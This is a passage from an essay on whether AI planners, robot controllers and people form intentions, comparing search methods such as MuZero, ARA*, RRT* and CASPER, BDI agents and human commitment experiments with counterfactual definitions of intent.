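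The counts can also be replaced. Grill and colleagues built a version of MuZero that computes the best shares directly from the values, the prior probabilities and the total number of simulations. With only five simulations per move in Ms. Pacman, it did much better than the original. Five visits can express only coarse shares, and a good move found late may need many more visits before the counts reflect its value. With 50 simulations, choosing actions from the computed shares instead of the counts made no noticeable difference. A program with a long enough search could therefore ignore the individual counts when it acts and perform about as well. The computed shares amount to a policy for a single position, and they are a better candidate for the intention than the counts that approximate them.

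### A search that fixes its visit counts in advance

This interpretation of the counts depends on the rule for allocating visits. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, replaced that rule at the root of the tree. They wanted a program that could learn from very few simulations. With so few, a search may do worse than the policy network that guides it. In one example, three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Sampling a move from these probabilities gives an average value of 0.2. Searching only the two most probable moves misses the third and gives a value of 0.

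Their program, Gumbel MuZero, therefore adds a random number to the logarithm of the network's probability for each move and takes the moves with the highest totals as candidates. Because the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing the candidates from the network's probabilities without drawing any move twice. The program then uses sequential halving, which divides the simulations equally between rounds, splits each round's simulations equally among the remaining candidates, and drops the worse half at the end of the round.

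With 16 simulations and four candidates, there are two rounds of eight. Each candidate gets two visits in the first round, and the two survivors get four more each in the second. The finalists therefore always end with six visits each, whatever the search finds. (Danihelka and colleagues usually started with more candidates than this in Go, but four keep the arithmetic short.)

To compare candidates, the program adds three things: the network's preference, the random number, and the move's average value multiplied by 50 plus the highest visit count so far. The multiplier is 52 after the first round and 56 after the second. Here is a made-up case:

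| Move | Preference plus random number | Value after 2 visits | Score | Value after 6 visits | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3.0 | 0.50 | 29.0 | 0.52 | 32.1 |
| E | 2.2 | 0.54 | 30.3 | 0.53 | 31.9 |
| F | 1.8 | 0.47 | 26.2 | dropped | |
| G | 1.0 | 0.49 | 26.5 | dropped | |

The program plays D, although E has the same number of visits and a slightly higher value. D wins because the network's preference and the random number together outweigh E's advantage in value. Swapping the finalists' visit counts, which would have changed AlphaGo's move, has no effect here. The counts still matter indirectly, because they determine how much weight the values get. If D and E kept these values but had 40 visits each, the multiplier would be 90 and the program would play E.

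When Danihelka and colleagues measured playing strength in 9 by 9 Go, they set the random numbers to zero, so only the network's preference and the values decided the move. But during training on that game, the program did better when it explored by drawing moves in proportion to their visits. D and E would then each have a 37.5 per cent chance of being drawn, but the schedule gives any two finalists that same chance.

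Equal visits didn't make Gumbel MuZero weaker. In 9 by 9 Go, ordinary MuZero failed to learn from 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned from two. On the full board, with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as MuZero.

Another version, Full Gumbel MuZero, also changes the rule below the root, where it chooses actions so that the visit shares match an improved policy as closely as possible. The visit counts at the root therefore mostly reflect a preset schedule, while the counts one level down reflect preferences among actions. Anyone inferring an intention from a visit count would first have to know which rule produced it.

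Sequential halving has one feature of an intention that AlphaGo's search lacked. Once the program has dropped F, it can't return to it during that search. Even if four more visits would have raised F's average to 0.60, enough to beat both finalists, the program doesn't make them. Bratman's traveller similarly stops considering the limousine once his other plans have ruled it out. But the program keeps only to a shortlist, before it has chosen any move, and its next search draws a new set of candidates.

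## Planners that lock part of the plan

Gumbel MuZero can't return to a move it has dropped, but only until the current search ends. A robot that moves while it is still planning has a longer-lasting problem, because it may already be carrying out part of a plan when the planner finds a better one. Designers can deal with this by locking the first part of the plan and letting the planner work on the rest. The locked part is then protected from better alternatives, unlike the cart's plan and AlphaGo's best line.

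### A plan that depends on when the search stops

Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun (2003), in *ARA*, describe an anytime planner based on A∗, a standard method for finding shortest paths. A∗ keeps a list of the places it has reached. It repeatedly expands the most promising one, which means that it examines the places one step beyond it. The most promising place s is the one with the lowest value of

f(s) = g(s) + ε × h(s),

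where g(s) is the cost of the best path found so far from the start to s, and h(s) is an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. If ε is 1, A∗ finds a shortest path. A larger ε inflates the estimate, so the search favours places that seem close to the goal.

Suppose one square is two steps from the start and an estimated six from the goal, while another is five steps from the start and an estimated four from the goal. With ε = 1 their scores are 8 and 9, so A∗ expands the first square. With ε = 2.5 the scores are 17 and 15, so it expands the second. The inflated search usually reaches the goal sooner, though its route may be up to ε times as long as the shortest one.

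ARA∗ starts with a large ε to get a path quickly, then lowers ε and searches again, reusing the earlier results that are still correct. Likhachev and colleagues illustrate this on a small grid, with ε set to 2.5, then 1.5, then 1. The three searches expand 13, 1 and 9 squares, or 23 in total. A single search with ε = 1 expands only 20, but it returns no path until it finishes.

If the shortest path had ten steps, stopping after the first search could leave the robot with a plan of up to 25 steps, and stopping after the second with one of up to 15. The map, the goal and the cost of each step would be the same in every case. So if the current plan is the robot's intention, the intention can depend on when the planner ran out of time.

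Likhachev and colleagues also used ARA∗ on an outdoor robot in an area about 90 metres across. The planner had to choose headings and speeds as well as positions, which gave more than 20 million possible states. Finding the best plan took about 11 seconds, but ARA∗ found a usable one in just over half a second. After 25 seconds, a robot that waited for the best plan would still have been near the start, while the robot running ARA∗ was much further along and its plan had become optimal on the way. The planner searches backwards from the destination, so its results stay valid as the robot moves. The path can change with each search, but the destination stays the same.

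### Locking the first stretch

In *Anytime Motion Planning using the RRT*, Karaman, Walter and colleagues (2011) used another anytime method to drive a robotic forklift. An RRT (rapidly-exploring random tree) is a tree of possible paths from the robot's position. The planner repeatedly picks a random point in the free space and extends the tree towards it from the nearest existing point. An improved version, RRT∗, connects each new point through whichever neighbour gives it the best path from the robot's position, then reroutes other neighbours through the new point if that improves their paths. As the tree grows, its best path almost surely approaches the best possible one, which isn't true of the plain RRT.

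The forklift's planner runs for a few seconds before the vehicle moves, about as long as it takes to put it in gear. It then repeats these steps until the forklift reaches its goal:

1. The planner picks the best path in the tree and locks the first part, up to a set time. Karaman and colleagues call this part the committed trajectory.
2. It deletes the branches that leave the locked part and makes the end of that part the new root of the tree.
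3. While the forklift drives along the locked part, the planner improves the paths beyond it.
4. When the forklift reaches the end of the locked part, the planner picks the best path again.

Suppose the planner has locked the first four metres of a 24-metre path, and there is a route that turns off after two metres and is five metres shorter overall. The planner can't find this route because it no longer grows branches from the locked part. The controller with the switching penalty would change sides for a large enough gain, but this planner keeps its committed trajectory however large the gain is.

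The planner also deletes points elsewhere in the tree if no path through them could be shorter than the best complete path it already has. Unlike the lock, this pruning can't remove a shorter path, so it doesn't commit the forklift to anything.

In simulations with two obstacles, Karaman and colleagues ran the RRT∗ planner 166 times and a plain RRT planner 191 times. The vehicle's path averaged 23.8 metres with RRT∗ (standard deviation 0.9) and 29.7 metres with RRT (standard deviation 7.5). In one RRT∗ run, the first plan went round the outside of an obstacle, but once the vehicle was moving, the planner found a shorter route between the two obstacles and switched to it. The real forklift's plans changed in similar ways as it crossed a 20-metre square of gravel with five obstacles. Because both planners locked the first part of the path, these tests show the benefit of improving the rest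 but don't isolate the effect of the lock.

The plain RRT often kept a long route because most of its tree had grown in that direction. Its plan persisted for the same reason as the weak solver's. A better search would have changed it, whereas the committed trajectory persists however well the planner searches.

### The next few seconds on a spacecraft

A planner can also lock activities instead of a stretch of path. *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling* (Chien, Knight and colleagues, 2000) describes CASPER, a spacecraft planner from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. CASPER keeps a schedule of activities such as drilling, taking pictures and sending data. As reports come in, it updates its forecast of the schedule's effects. If the forecast shows a conflict, such as more data than the memory can hold, CASPER repairs the schedule instead of making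 a new one.

The spacecraft keeps following the old schedule during a repair. If the repair took four seconds and moved an activity due in two, the activity would already have started by the time the new schedule was ready. CASPER therefore commits all activities due to start within a short window, typically several seconds, and the planner can't change them. Every repair must finish within that window.

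Chien and colleagues tested CASPER on a simulated comet lander with about 80 hours of work and 24 scientific goals. Drilling times, data compression and other conditions varied at random, and the ovens for heating samples could fail. They compared CASPER with a planner that used no feedback and with one that stopped everything after a failure and planned again from scratch. These are the averages when the planners used pessimistic estimates of the time and resources they would need:

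| Planner | Goals achieved | Invalid commands | Seconds to correct the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER | 15.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Stops and plans again | 10.6 | 13.8 | 23.1 |
| Uses no feedback | 1.7 | 48.2 | never corrects it |

CASPER still issued some invalid commands because it needed time to correct a faulty plan. A committed activity can go ahead even if the latest report shows that it will fail.

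The uncommitted part of the schedule also tended to persist. The simulator sent about 18,000 updates in each run, and on average only 86 caused conflicts that CASPER needed to handle. The prototype responded only to conflicts, so if drilling finished early and left time for another sample, CASPER didn't look for a better schedule. Chien and colleagues considered this a limitation and were working on it. But it closely resembles Bratman's default of leaving a settled question closed, since CASPER could pass up a slightly better option even where its schedule wasn't locked.

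CASPER's plans for the distant future are also similar to Bratman's partial plans. High-level goals are active however far away they are, but the planner works out the details only as the goals approach, since it would probably have to redo any details it worked out earlier. Waiting also saves memory. *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes the version of CASPER that flew on the satellite Earth Observing-1. A typical week included more than 100 observations, each consisting of over 78 activities, and a detailed schedule for the week would have used up the 32 megabytes available to the planner. With a less detailed schedule, Friday's observation can already be a goal on Monday, before the planner has worked out any of the steps.

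### Commitment as a rule for dropping goals

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque define commitment without mentioning a locked stretch of time. An agent has what they call a persistent goal if it meets three conditions:

- It believes that the goal has not yet been achieved.
- It has chosen to pursue a future in which the goal is achieved.
- It will not give up the goal before it believes either that it has achieved it or that it never will.

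Cohen and Levesque define intending an action as having a persistent goal of doing it and of believing, just beforehand, that one is about to do it. The belief excludes cases in which the agent does the action by accident. They consider an agent fanatical if it gives up such a goal only when it believes the goal is achieved or impossible, so they also define a weaker commitment, which the agent can drop if it stops believing in the reason for it. For example, someone who intends to buy milk for a guest can drop the intention if the guest cancels.

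By this definition, the forklift's destination is a good candidate for its intention, because the planner keeps it through every change of path until the forklift arrives. The committed trajectory is a worse candidate. An agent in Cohen and Levesque's theory can't keep a goal it believes is impossible, but the forklift's planner has no rule for reopening the locked part if something blocks it, so a vehicle working around people would need a separate way to stop.

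The definition gives the conditions for dropping a goal but doesn't specify how often the agent should check them. Checking takes time, and Bratman and colleagues point out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in a way that undermines its assumptions.

### How often to reconsider

Computer scientists have studied this problem with belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that first choose what to achieve and then how to achieve it. A "bold" BDI agent doesn't reconsider until it finishes its current plan, while a "cautious" one reconsiders after every action.

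*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared agents of this kind in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and the agent scores points by filling them. *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* (Simari and Parsons, 2004) reports that an agent's performance in these experiments depended on how often it reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much information it had and how reliably its actions worked.

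In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated and extended the experiments in a more complicated Tileworld, where the agent also had to manage its fuel and scored more by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. Her agent used a filter based on her earlier work with Bratman and Israel. The filter kept the agent from considering new options that conflicted with its existing goals, unless they seemed important enough to trigger an override. Pollack tested 14 strengths of commitment at 11 speeds of change, running each combination 51 times. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before it had finished its plan, while the least committed one always stopped to weigh the changes it noticed.

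The most committed agent scored higher on average at every speed, although the difference wasn't statistically significant at the slowest and fastest speeds. Its advantage grew as the world sped up, then shrank. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. When the world changes slowly, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them, so the filter saves little. At higher speeds, considering every option takes up time the agent needs for acting. But as the world gets faster still, the agent can complete only a small share of the available tasks, so it loses more by ignoring a good one.

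Within the range she tested, the speed of change therefore affected how much commitment helped, but the most committed agent never did worse than the least committed one. This is good evidence that commitment can help an agent whose deliberation delays its actions. Replanning doesn't delay the cart, so the result doesn't give its designers a reason to add commitment.

### Comparing intentions with a policy

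An agent that already has a policy doesn't need to deliberate during the task. Simari and Parsons compared such an agent with a BDI agent in a version of Tileworld where the agent scores just by reaching a hole. To find the best policy, they treated the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that gives the probable results and the reward of each action in each state.

The difficulty is the number of states. On a grid of n by n squares, the agent can be in n² places and each square may or may not contain a hole, so there are n² × 2^(n²) states. This is about a million for a 4 by 4 grid, 839 million for 5 by 5, and about 10¹²³ for 20 by 20. Simari and Parsons therefore used approximate policies for larger grids. Some were based on only the nearest one, two or three holes. Another combined the solutions for four overlapping 4 by 4 grids around the agent.

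On a 7 by 7 grid, the best approximate policy reached a larger share of the holes than the BDI agent, even when the BDI agent could plan instantly. On a 20 by 20 grid, the BDI agent did at least as well as the approximate policies at every speed, and much better when the world changed slowly. Simari and Parsons describe these results as preliminary.

The result on the large grid is weak evidence for the value of commitment. One policy could consider only three squares in each direction, and the other only three holes, while the BDI agent could see the whole grid. The agent could use this information with little computation because it planned a route to one hole at a time. This suggests that having a single goal made planning easier, but it doesn't show that the agent gained anything by sticking to that goal when a better one appeared.

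### Extracting an intention from a policy

It may be possible to work out an intention from an existing policy. *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) gives a method. Starting from the agent's current state, the method follows the policy, assuming that each action has its most likely result, until it reaches a state whose value is a local maximum. That state is the intention, and the sequence of actions leading to it is the plan.

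For example, a robot might be in a corridor of nine squares with a charger at each end, and its policy might be to go to the nearer charger. If the robot is in square 6, the method follows the policy through squares 7 and 8 to the charger in square 9. The robot's intention is then to be in square 9 and its plan is to move right three times, and neither has to be stored in the robot.

Suppose someone pushes the robot back to square 4. The policy hasn't changed, but the method now gives the charger in square 1 as the intention. A bold BDI agent that had already chosen square 9 might still walk the five squares there, although the charger in square 1 is only three squares away. The method therefore recovers a goal and a plan from the policy, but not commitment to that goal.

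Simari and Parsons also prove that the two kinds of agent agree if the BDI agent always chooses the intention and the plan with the highest expected utility, and both agents break ties in the same way. The BDI agent's plans then follow the best policy. But this agent would drop an intention whenever a better one was available, so the proof covers only agents without the kind of commitment that Bratman has in mind.

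They can also turn a plan into a policy. They assign increasing rewards to the steps of the plan, such as 1, 2 and 3, and use a standard algorithm to spread values to the other states. An agent that strays from the plan will then have an action that helps it get back. The policy is only a "snapshot" and may no longer be valid if the agent changes its intention. To represent the bold robot in the corridor, the policy would need a state that includes both the robot's square and the charger it had chosen. The policy could then send the robot from square 4 to square 9, but the robot would again be storing something very like an intention.

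### Is the locked part the intention?

The locked part of the forklift's path does better on the first four questions than any earlier candidate from inside a planner. The steering follows it, so changing it would change where the forklift goes. It stays the same even when a better route exists. It constrains later planning, because every new path must begin where it ends. It is also a good forecast. If a projector displayed the next four metres of the path on the ground, a person working nearby would know where not to stand, whereas a display of the whole path might change several times before the forklift got there.

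The main difficulty with treating the locked part as the intention is what determines its length. CASPER's window has to be long enough for a repair to finish. If a faster processor cut the longest repair from ten seconds to one, the designers could shorten the window by nine seconds, and on this view the spacecraft would intend less of the same drilling operation. Karaman and colleagues leave the length to the designer, who might base it on braking distance. A vehicle that can slow down by 5 metres per second every second needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 40 metres from 20, so doubling the speed would make the intention four times as long.

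A defender of the locked part could reply that Bratman also traces intentions partly to limited time for thinking, but on his account, keeping a question closed has benefits of its own. Chien and colleagues lock the next few seconds of the plan because the planner can't change them in time. They try to make repairs as quick as possible, so that CASPER is less likely to have to carry out a faulty part of the old plan. A diver who has left the board can't reconsider either, but her commitment to the dive consisted in not turning back while she still could.

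The locked part also leaves out the goals that people most readily call intentions. The comet lander's mission was to drill for samples and, after several days, bring one back to an orbiting spacecraft for return to Earth. If only committed activities counted as intentions, the lander would not intend to bring the sample back until a few seconds before it took off. Someone who asked what the forklift was doing would expect to hear its destination, not just the next four metres of its route.

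One can accept part of the case for the lock by using Bratman's distinction between present-directed and future-directed intentions. The committed trajectory guides a movement that has already begun, so it is a reasonable candidate for a present-directed intention. The destination is a better candidate for a future-directed one, but the forklift, like AlphaGo, has no other goal that might compete with it. Pollack's agent does have competing goals. Its filter protects its adopted goals from options that are somewhat better, and the override lets it respond to an important option. The agent can also keep a goal for much longer than it takes to compute a plan, so neither objection to the locked part applies to the goals that the filter protects.

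## People compared with an agent that replans at every step

Pollack could make her agent more or less committed by adjusting its filter, but nobody can adjust a person's planning this way, so psychologists have to infer commitment from behaviour. Shaozhe Cheng, Tao Gao and their colleagues, at Zhejiang University and the University of California, Los Angeles, gave people and a computer program the same navigation task. They interfered just as each player first showed where it was going.

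The first report, *Intention beyond Desire* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2021), described four patterns that appeared in people but not in the program. People kept to a plan after a setback and avoided paths that might tempt them to change it. Their commitment formed gradually, and they chose their next goal before reaching the current one.

### A push at the moment of choice

The full experiments appeared two years later in *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). In the first, 50 students used the arrow keys to move a hungry character around a 15-by-15 grid. Each map had two restaurants equally far from the character, between 8 and 12 steps away. The students had to reach either one in as few steps as possible, and could earn a small bonus for doing so. The instructions didn't mention intentions or commitment, but they did warn of a 10 per cent chance at every step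 that a random drift would push the character to a nearby square.

Each student played ten rounds, and only the first nine had random drifts. In the tenth, the computer waited for the first step that would take the character towards one restaurant and away from the other, then moved the character one square in the opposite direction. Suppose both restaurants are six steps away when the player presses the right arrow. The character moves left instead, leaving it seven steps from the restaurant on the right and five from the one on the left. Carrying on to the right will take two more steps than switching. In a questionnaire afterwards, none of the students reported noticing anything unusual about the last drift.

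The program treated the task as a Markov decision process. For each square, it computed the expected future reward Q of each move, counting both restaurants as rewards, and chose moves with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ). The constant β set how noisy its choices were. The program computed this policy in advance, but the effect was the same as replanning at every step, because its next move depended only on its current square.

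After the push, 35 of the 50 students (70 per cent) still went to the restaurant they had first headed for, while the program did so in none of its 50 runs. Some of the random drifts in earlier rounds also made the other restaurant closer. In those cases, the students kept to their original choice 12 times out of 14, and the program in none of 10.

Without a push of this kind, the students and the program were hard to tell apart. Over the first nine rounds, the students reached the restaurant they had first headed for 96 per cent of the time, and the program did so 92 per cent of the time. The program usually kept to its first choice because that restaurant was usually still the closer one. The push showed that nothing stopped the program from switching when the other restaurant became slightly better.

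### Paths that close off a choice

The second experiment added barriers to the grid. On some maps, 20 students came to a crossroads where both paths were equally short, but one led to a single restaurant and the other kept both restaurants within reach. The program had no preference between these paths, but the students took the path to a single restaurant 65 per cent of the time when the crossroads was two steps from the start, 86 per cent at four steps and 80 per cent at six. Cheng and colleagues compare this choice to that of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song.

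When the crossroads came immediately or after one step, the students chose the path to a single restaurant slightly less than half the time. This could have been chance, but a repeat of the experiment with people recruited online suggests that it wasn't. They took that path 64 per cent of the time after four steps but only 34 per cent when they started at the crossroads. People who haven't decided where to go seem to prefer to keep both options open. A second group played on maps with the same barriers but with the restaurants moved slightly, so that both paths left both restaurants within reach. This group had no clear preference, so the layout of the barriers can't explain the result.

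The crossroads are the best evidence that commitment forms gradually. Cheng and colleagues also found that in the first experiment, the later students first revealed their choice, the more likely they were to keep to it. They suggest that longer deliberation strengthens commitment. But this analysis included the rounds with random drifts. After turning, a player who turns late usually spends fewer steps at nearly equal distances from the two restaurants, so a drift has fewer chances to make the other restaurant closer. Part of the effect may therefore come from the geometry of the grid.

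### Choosing the next goal early

In the third experiment, 20 students played a game like Pac-Man with two dots on the screen. Whenever they ate one, a new dot appeared and the other stayed where it was. If they had already decided to eat the remaining dot next, they should have favoured it even when the new one was equally close.

The students preferred old dots, although distance mattered more. They chose the old dot 17 per cent of the time when it was five steps farther away than the new one, but chose the new dot only 4 per cent of the time when it was five steps farther away than the old one. When the distances were equal, they started towards old dots about 50 milliseconds sooner. The program did not favour old dots.

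In *The development of commitment* (2023), Zhai, Cheng and colleagues gave a shorter version of this game to 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds. When the two dots were equally far away, the six-year-olds chose the old dot 58 per cent of the time, close to the adults' 60 per cent. The five-year-olds chose it only 42 per cent of the time, favouring the new dot. In a separate task, each animal picture could help the children prepare for the next one. Children who made more use of this cue tended to choose the old dot more often (a correlation of 0.40). This fits the suggestion that commitment depends on keeping attention on a goal in advance, but both abilities develop at about this age, so one needn't cause the other.

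Evidence suggests that five-year-olds do have intentions. Chu and Schulz (2022), cited by Cheng and colleagues, had adults and children aged four to six choose which of two characters to help, such as a hungry kitten or a lost one. Both age groups tended to keep to their choice even when it later became the harder one. Children may therefore be able to commit to the goal they are pursuing at a younger age than they can commit to the next one.

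### The effect of other people

Cheng and Gao's group suspects that people learned to commit to private goals by first committing to shared ones. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated the original push in four settings, with 50 people in each.

| Setting | Kept to the original restaurant |
|---|---|
| Alone in a room | 56% |
| Someone else in the room, reading a book | 86% |
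| Playing beside a program they believed was a person | 88% |
| Playing beside a real person | 92% |

The figure for people playing alone is lower than the original 70 per cent, but with 50 people in each group this difference could easily be due to chance. The effect of company is much larger. In the first nine rounds, players accompanied by the person reading wasted no more steps than people playing alone, which suggests that the company didn't make them careless. When two players shared the screen, they usually went to different restaurants, even though the instructions said it didn't matter if they chose the same one.

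According to *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), people who commit when alone are acting for an "inner eye", an imagined audience that has replaced a real one. That paper, a summary of the work, reported that people committed sooner when observed, but the longer paper found that an observer did not affect timing. The effect on the strength of commitment was consistent across all three social settings.

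These results show that the presence of other people strengthens commitment, but they are weaker evidence about where commitment came from, since a person may run faster in front of a crowd without having learned to run for an audience. Cheng and colleagues also point out that children make joint commitments from about the age of three, well before they commit to private goals in the dot game. However, those ages come from very different tasks, and more than half the people who played alone still kept to their choice.

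### Noise, habit and the cost of replanning

Some people may have gone to the more distant restaurant by accident. Simple carelessness can't explain the result, because in the later study players who were alone ended up at the worse restaurant in only 1.8 per cent of rounds with random drifts, compared with 56 per cent after the deliberate push. They could still have misjudged a difference of two steps, which the rounds with random drifts can't rule out because most of those drifts left the original restaurant clearly closer. But if misjudgement were the only cause, people should have gone to each restaurant about equally often, and they favoured the one they had started towards.

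Habit is harder to rule out. A player who has just pressed the right arrow may simply press it again. The dot game avoids this problem, since the new dot appears before the player has made any move towards the old one. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the cost of switching actions can't explain the preference. However, the old dot has been on the screen longer, and a player has to find the new one before moving towards it. This could account for some of the 50 milliseconds, and perhaps for some of the choices. The crossroads results are harder to explain by habit, because the preference disappeared when only the restaurants moved.

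The third alternative is that people kept to their plans to avoid the effort of making new ones. Cheng and colleagues accept that this could explain why people carried on after a push, though they doubt that replanning on an empty grid takes much effort. They think it explains the crossroads less well, since a player must do extra work to find out which path closes off a restaurant. *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) adds that people who reached the crossroads later had more time to think, so their choices should have been closer to the program's, but were further from them.

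For Bratman, though, saving effort is one of the reasons for having intentions, so this alternative might explain why people commit without showing that they don't. The experiments don't show whether the players noticed that the other restaurant was closer. If they noticed and carried on anyway, they kept to their choice despite a better option. If they never looked, they were following a habit of not reconsidering, which Bratman also counts as part of having an intention.

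### Does the optimal agent lack an intention?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that intention is a mental state distinct from desire, and that the program acts on desires alone. The program's score of zero is weak support for the second claim, because its design guaranteed a score near zero. Its move depends only on its current square, so where it was heading before can't affect the move. The researchers describe the program's results mostly as a check that the maps worked as planned.

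A better reason is that, before the program turns, no fact about it settles which restaurant it will visit. While both restaurants are equally far away, its policy makes turning left and turning right equally likely, and it stores nothing that favours either. So it can't yet intend to visit one in particular. After it turns, whether it has such an intention depends on the theory of intention. Sinhababu could allow it a brief intention to go right, which ends with the push. Bratman would require some resistance to the push, and the program has none. On either view, it keeps the more general goal of reaching a restaurant until it gets there.

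The comparison does not show that a reward-maximizing machine must lack commitment, since the 2022 study added commitment to the same kind of program. At first the new program pursues both restaurants. After each move, it calculates how likely an observer would think each destination is, given the moves so far. Once the two probabilities differ by more than 0.08, it picks a restaurant at random, weighted by those probabilities, and ignores the reward for the other. It also gets a bonus for moves that would make its choice clearer to the observer.

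The new program took the path to a single restaurant 59 per cent of the time overall, and more often when the crossroads came later, as people did. The researchers had chosen two of its settings to match people's choices at the crossroads, so this agreement isn't surprising. But with the same settings, it also returned to its original restaurant after 90 per cent of the pushes that left the two restaurants equally close. People did so 95 per cent of the time, and the program without commitment did so 55 per cent of the time.

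### Running the test on a machine

An engineer could run a similar test on a robot controlled by MPC. She would give it two equally good charging points, wait until it first moved towards one, and then push it so that the other became slightly better. The other should be strictly better because, if the two plans tie, a solver that starts from the old plan may return it every time, even if it would switch to a better one. For the same reason, people's 70 per cent in the first experiment is better evidence of commitment than their 95 per cent.

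A moving robot also has momentum, so continuing may take less time or energy than turning round, even if the other charging point is closer. The engineer could control for this by starting an identical robot with an empty memory from the same position and speed, and giving both robots exact measurements. If the new robot turns round and the original carries on, something in the original's memory must be the cause. She could then clear one stored item at a time to find it, and use larger pushes to measure how strongly that item keeps the robot on its course.

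| Planner | Likely result after a small push | What would make it switch | What this would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with an exact solver | Switches | The small push is enough | The old plan has no protection |
| MPC with a weak solver that starts from the old plan | May carry on | A more thorough search | It had missed the better plan |
| MPC with a switching penalty | Carries on | A push that outweighs the penalty | Commitment of limited strength |
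| Planner with a locked first stretch | Carries on | Reaching the end of the stretch | Commitment while the lock lasts |
| Tree search | Usually switches | If it carries on, more simulations | Too little search |

Tree search can give this result even though a program like AlphaGo keeps part of its old tree. If the search allows for pushes, the statistics it keeps describe the position where the robot has landed. They should already favour the closer charging point, though there may be too few of them to be reliable.

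The test measures only whether an agent keeps its chosen goal when a rival goal becomes the better option, and a machine that passes might do nothing else that intentions do. The same limit applies to the people in the first experiment. If carrying on after the push is evidence that they were committed to a restaurant, it is also evidence that a controller with a switching penalty is committed. Any reason for saying that only the people had an intention must come from something else they can do.

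## Definitions that test the choice instead of reading the plan

Cheng and colleagues pushed a player off course after it had shown where it was going, and watched whether it kept to its choice. Another approach is to ask why an agent made its choice. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Alice, who waters her plants. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. We can conclude this from what would have changed her choice, without finding a plan in her head. This approach is attractive for the cart because nobody has to pick one of its many plans as the intention.

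### Taking away the reason to act

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) made this idea precise in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe the world with a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations that determine each variable's value from the values of its causes. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and its utility function measures how much it values each complete outcome. The agent intends an action if it performs the action, has at least one alternative, and expects no alternative to turn out better.

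To find out which outcomes the agent intends, they compare its action a with a reference set of alternatives. The agent intends to affect the variables in a set O if, for some alternative a′,

expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of a′ with O fixed at the values a would give it,

and no smaller set would be enough. In other words, once the agent is sure of getting those values, it has no further reason to prefer a.

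In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb under a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, but if only Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it. So he intends to kill Rufus and not Sibella. If each death is instead worth 50 to him, he would still have a reason to plant the bomb if only one of them were going to die anyway. He would lose that reason only if both were, so he intends to kill both.

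What someone intends can depend on the alternatives. In another example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is a job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intentions are "model dependent" and that people may disagree about the right model.

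They add that an agent intends a result only if that result is the best the action could produce. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, objects that this is too strict, because an agent may aim for a result that is merely good enough.

### The definition in three steps

Ward and colleagues keep the comparison with alternatives but drop the requirement that the result be the best possible. They build up their own definition in three steps:

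1. Suppose an agent could be sure of getting a certain outcome even if it acted differently. If some other action would then be just as good as the one it chose, it intended to cause that outcome. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire. If her car were going to be destroyed anyway, he still would. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.
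2. An agent may act for several reasons at once, as Louis does when he wants both people dead. It intends all the outcomes in a set if guaranteeing the whole set would make another action just as good and guaranteeing only part of the set wouldn't.
3. An agent may intend different outcomes in different circumstances. A spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or to the west. He intends them to go east in the circumstances where the mines are in the east, and west where they are in the west. If a submarine misses the signal and wanders into the mines by chance, he didn't intentionally cause that. The set of circumstances, like the set of outcomes, must therefore contain nothing unnecessary.

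The third step matters in their example of a program that recommends videos and gets utility whenever the user is watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program the most utility but is outside its influence. According to Ward and colleagues, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the program intends the user to watch only in this case. The new definition gives the opposite result. Ward and colleagues prove that, in the agent's own model of the world, its decision is a cause of everything it intends. In *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, Beddor and Goldstein argue on different grounds for a similar restriction, that people can intend only what they believe they control.

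### Testing an agent from the outside

The definition so far is subjective because it relies on the agent's own causal model and utility function. Researchers can rarely read these from a trained neural network, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which uses a model of the actual environment. Instead of comparing utilities, the researcher guarantees the outcome and observes whether the agent changes its policy.

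The two versions agree if the agent responds to every such change in its environment with the best available policy, and prefers its original policy to the alternative only when the original is strictly better. The second condition deals with ties. If Bob were sure of his money and didn't care whether the garage burned, he might still start the fire, and an observer would wrongly conclude that he hadn't done it for the money. An agent with a little inertia could mislead the observer in the same way, by keeping a policy that no longer has any advantage.

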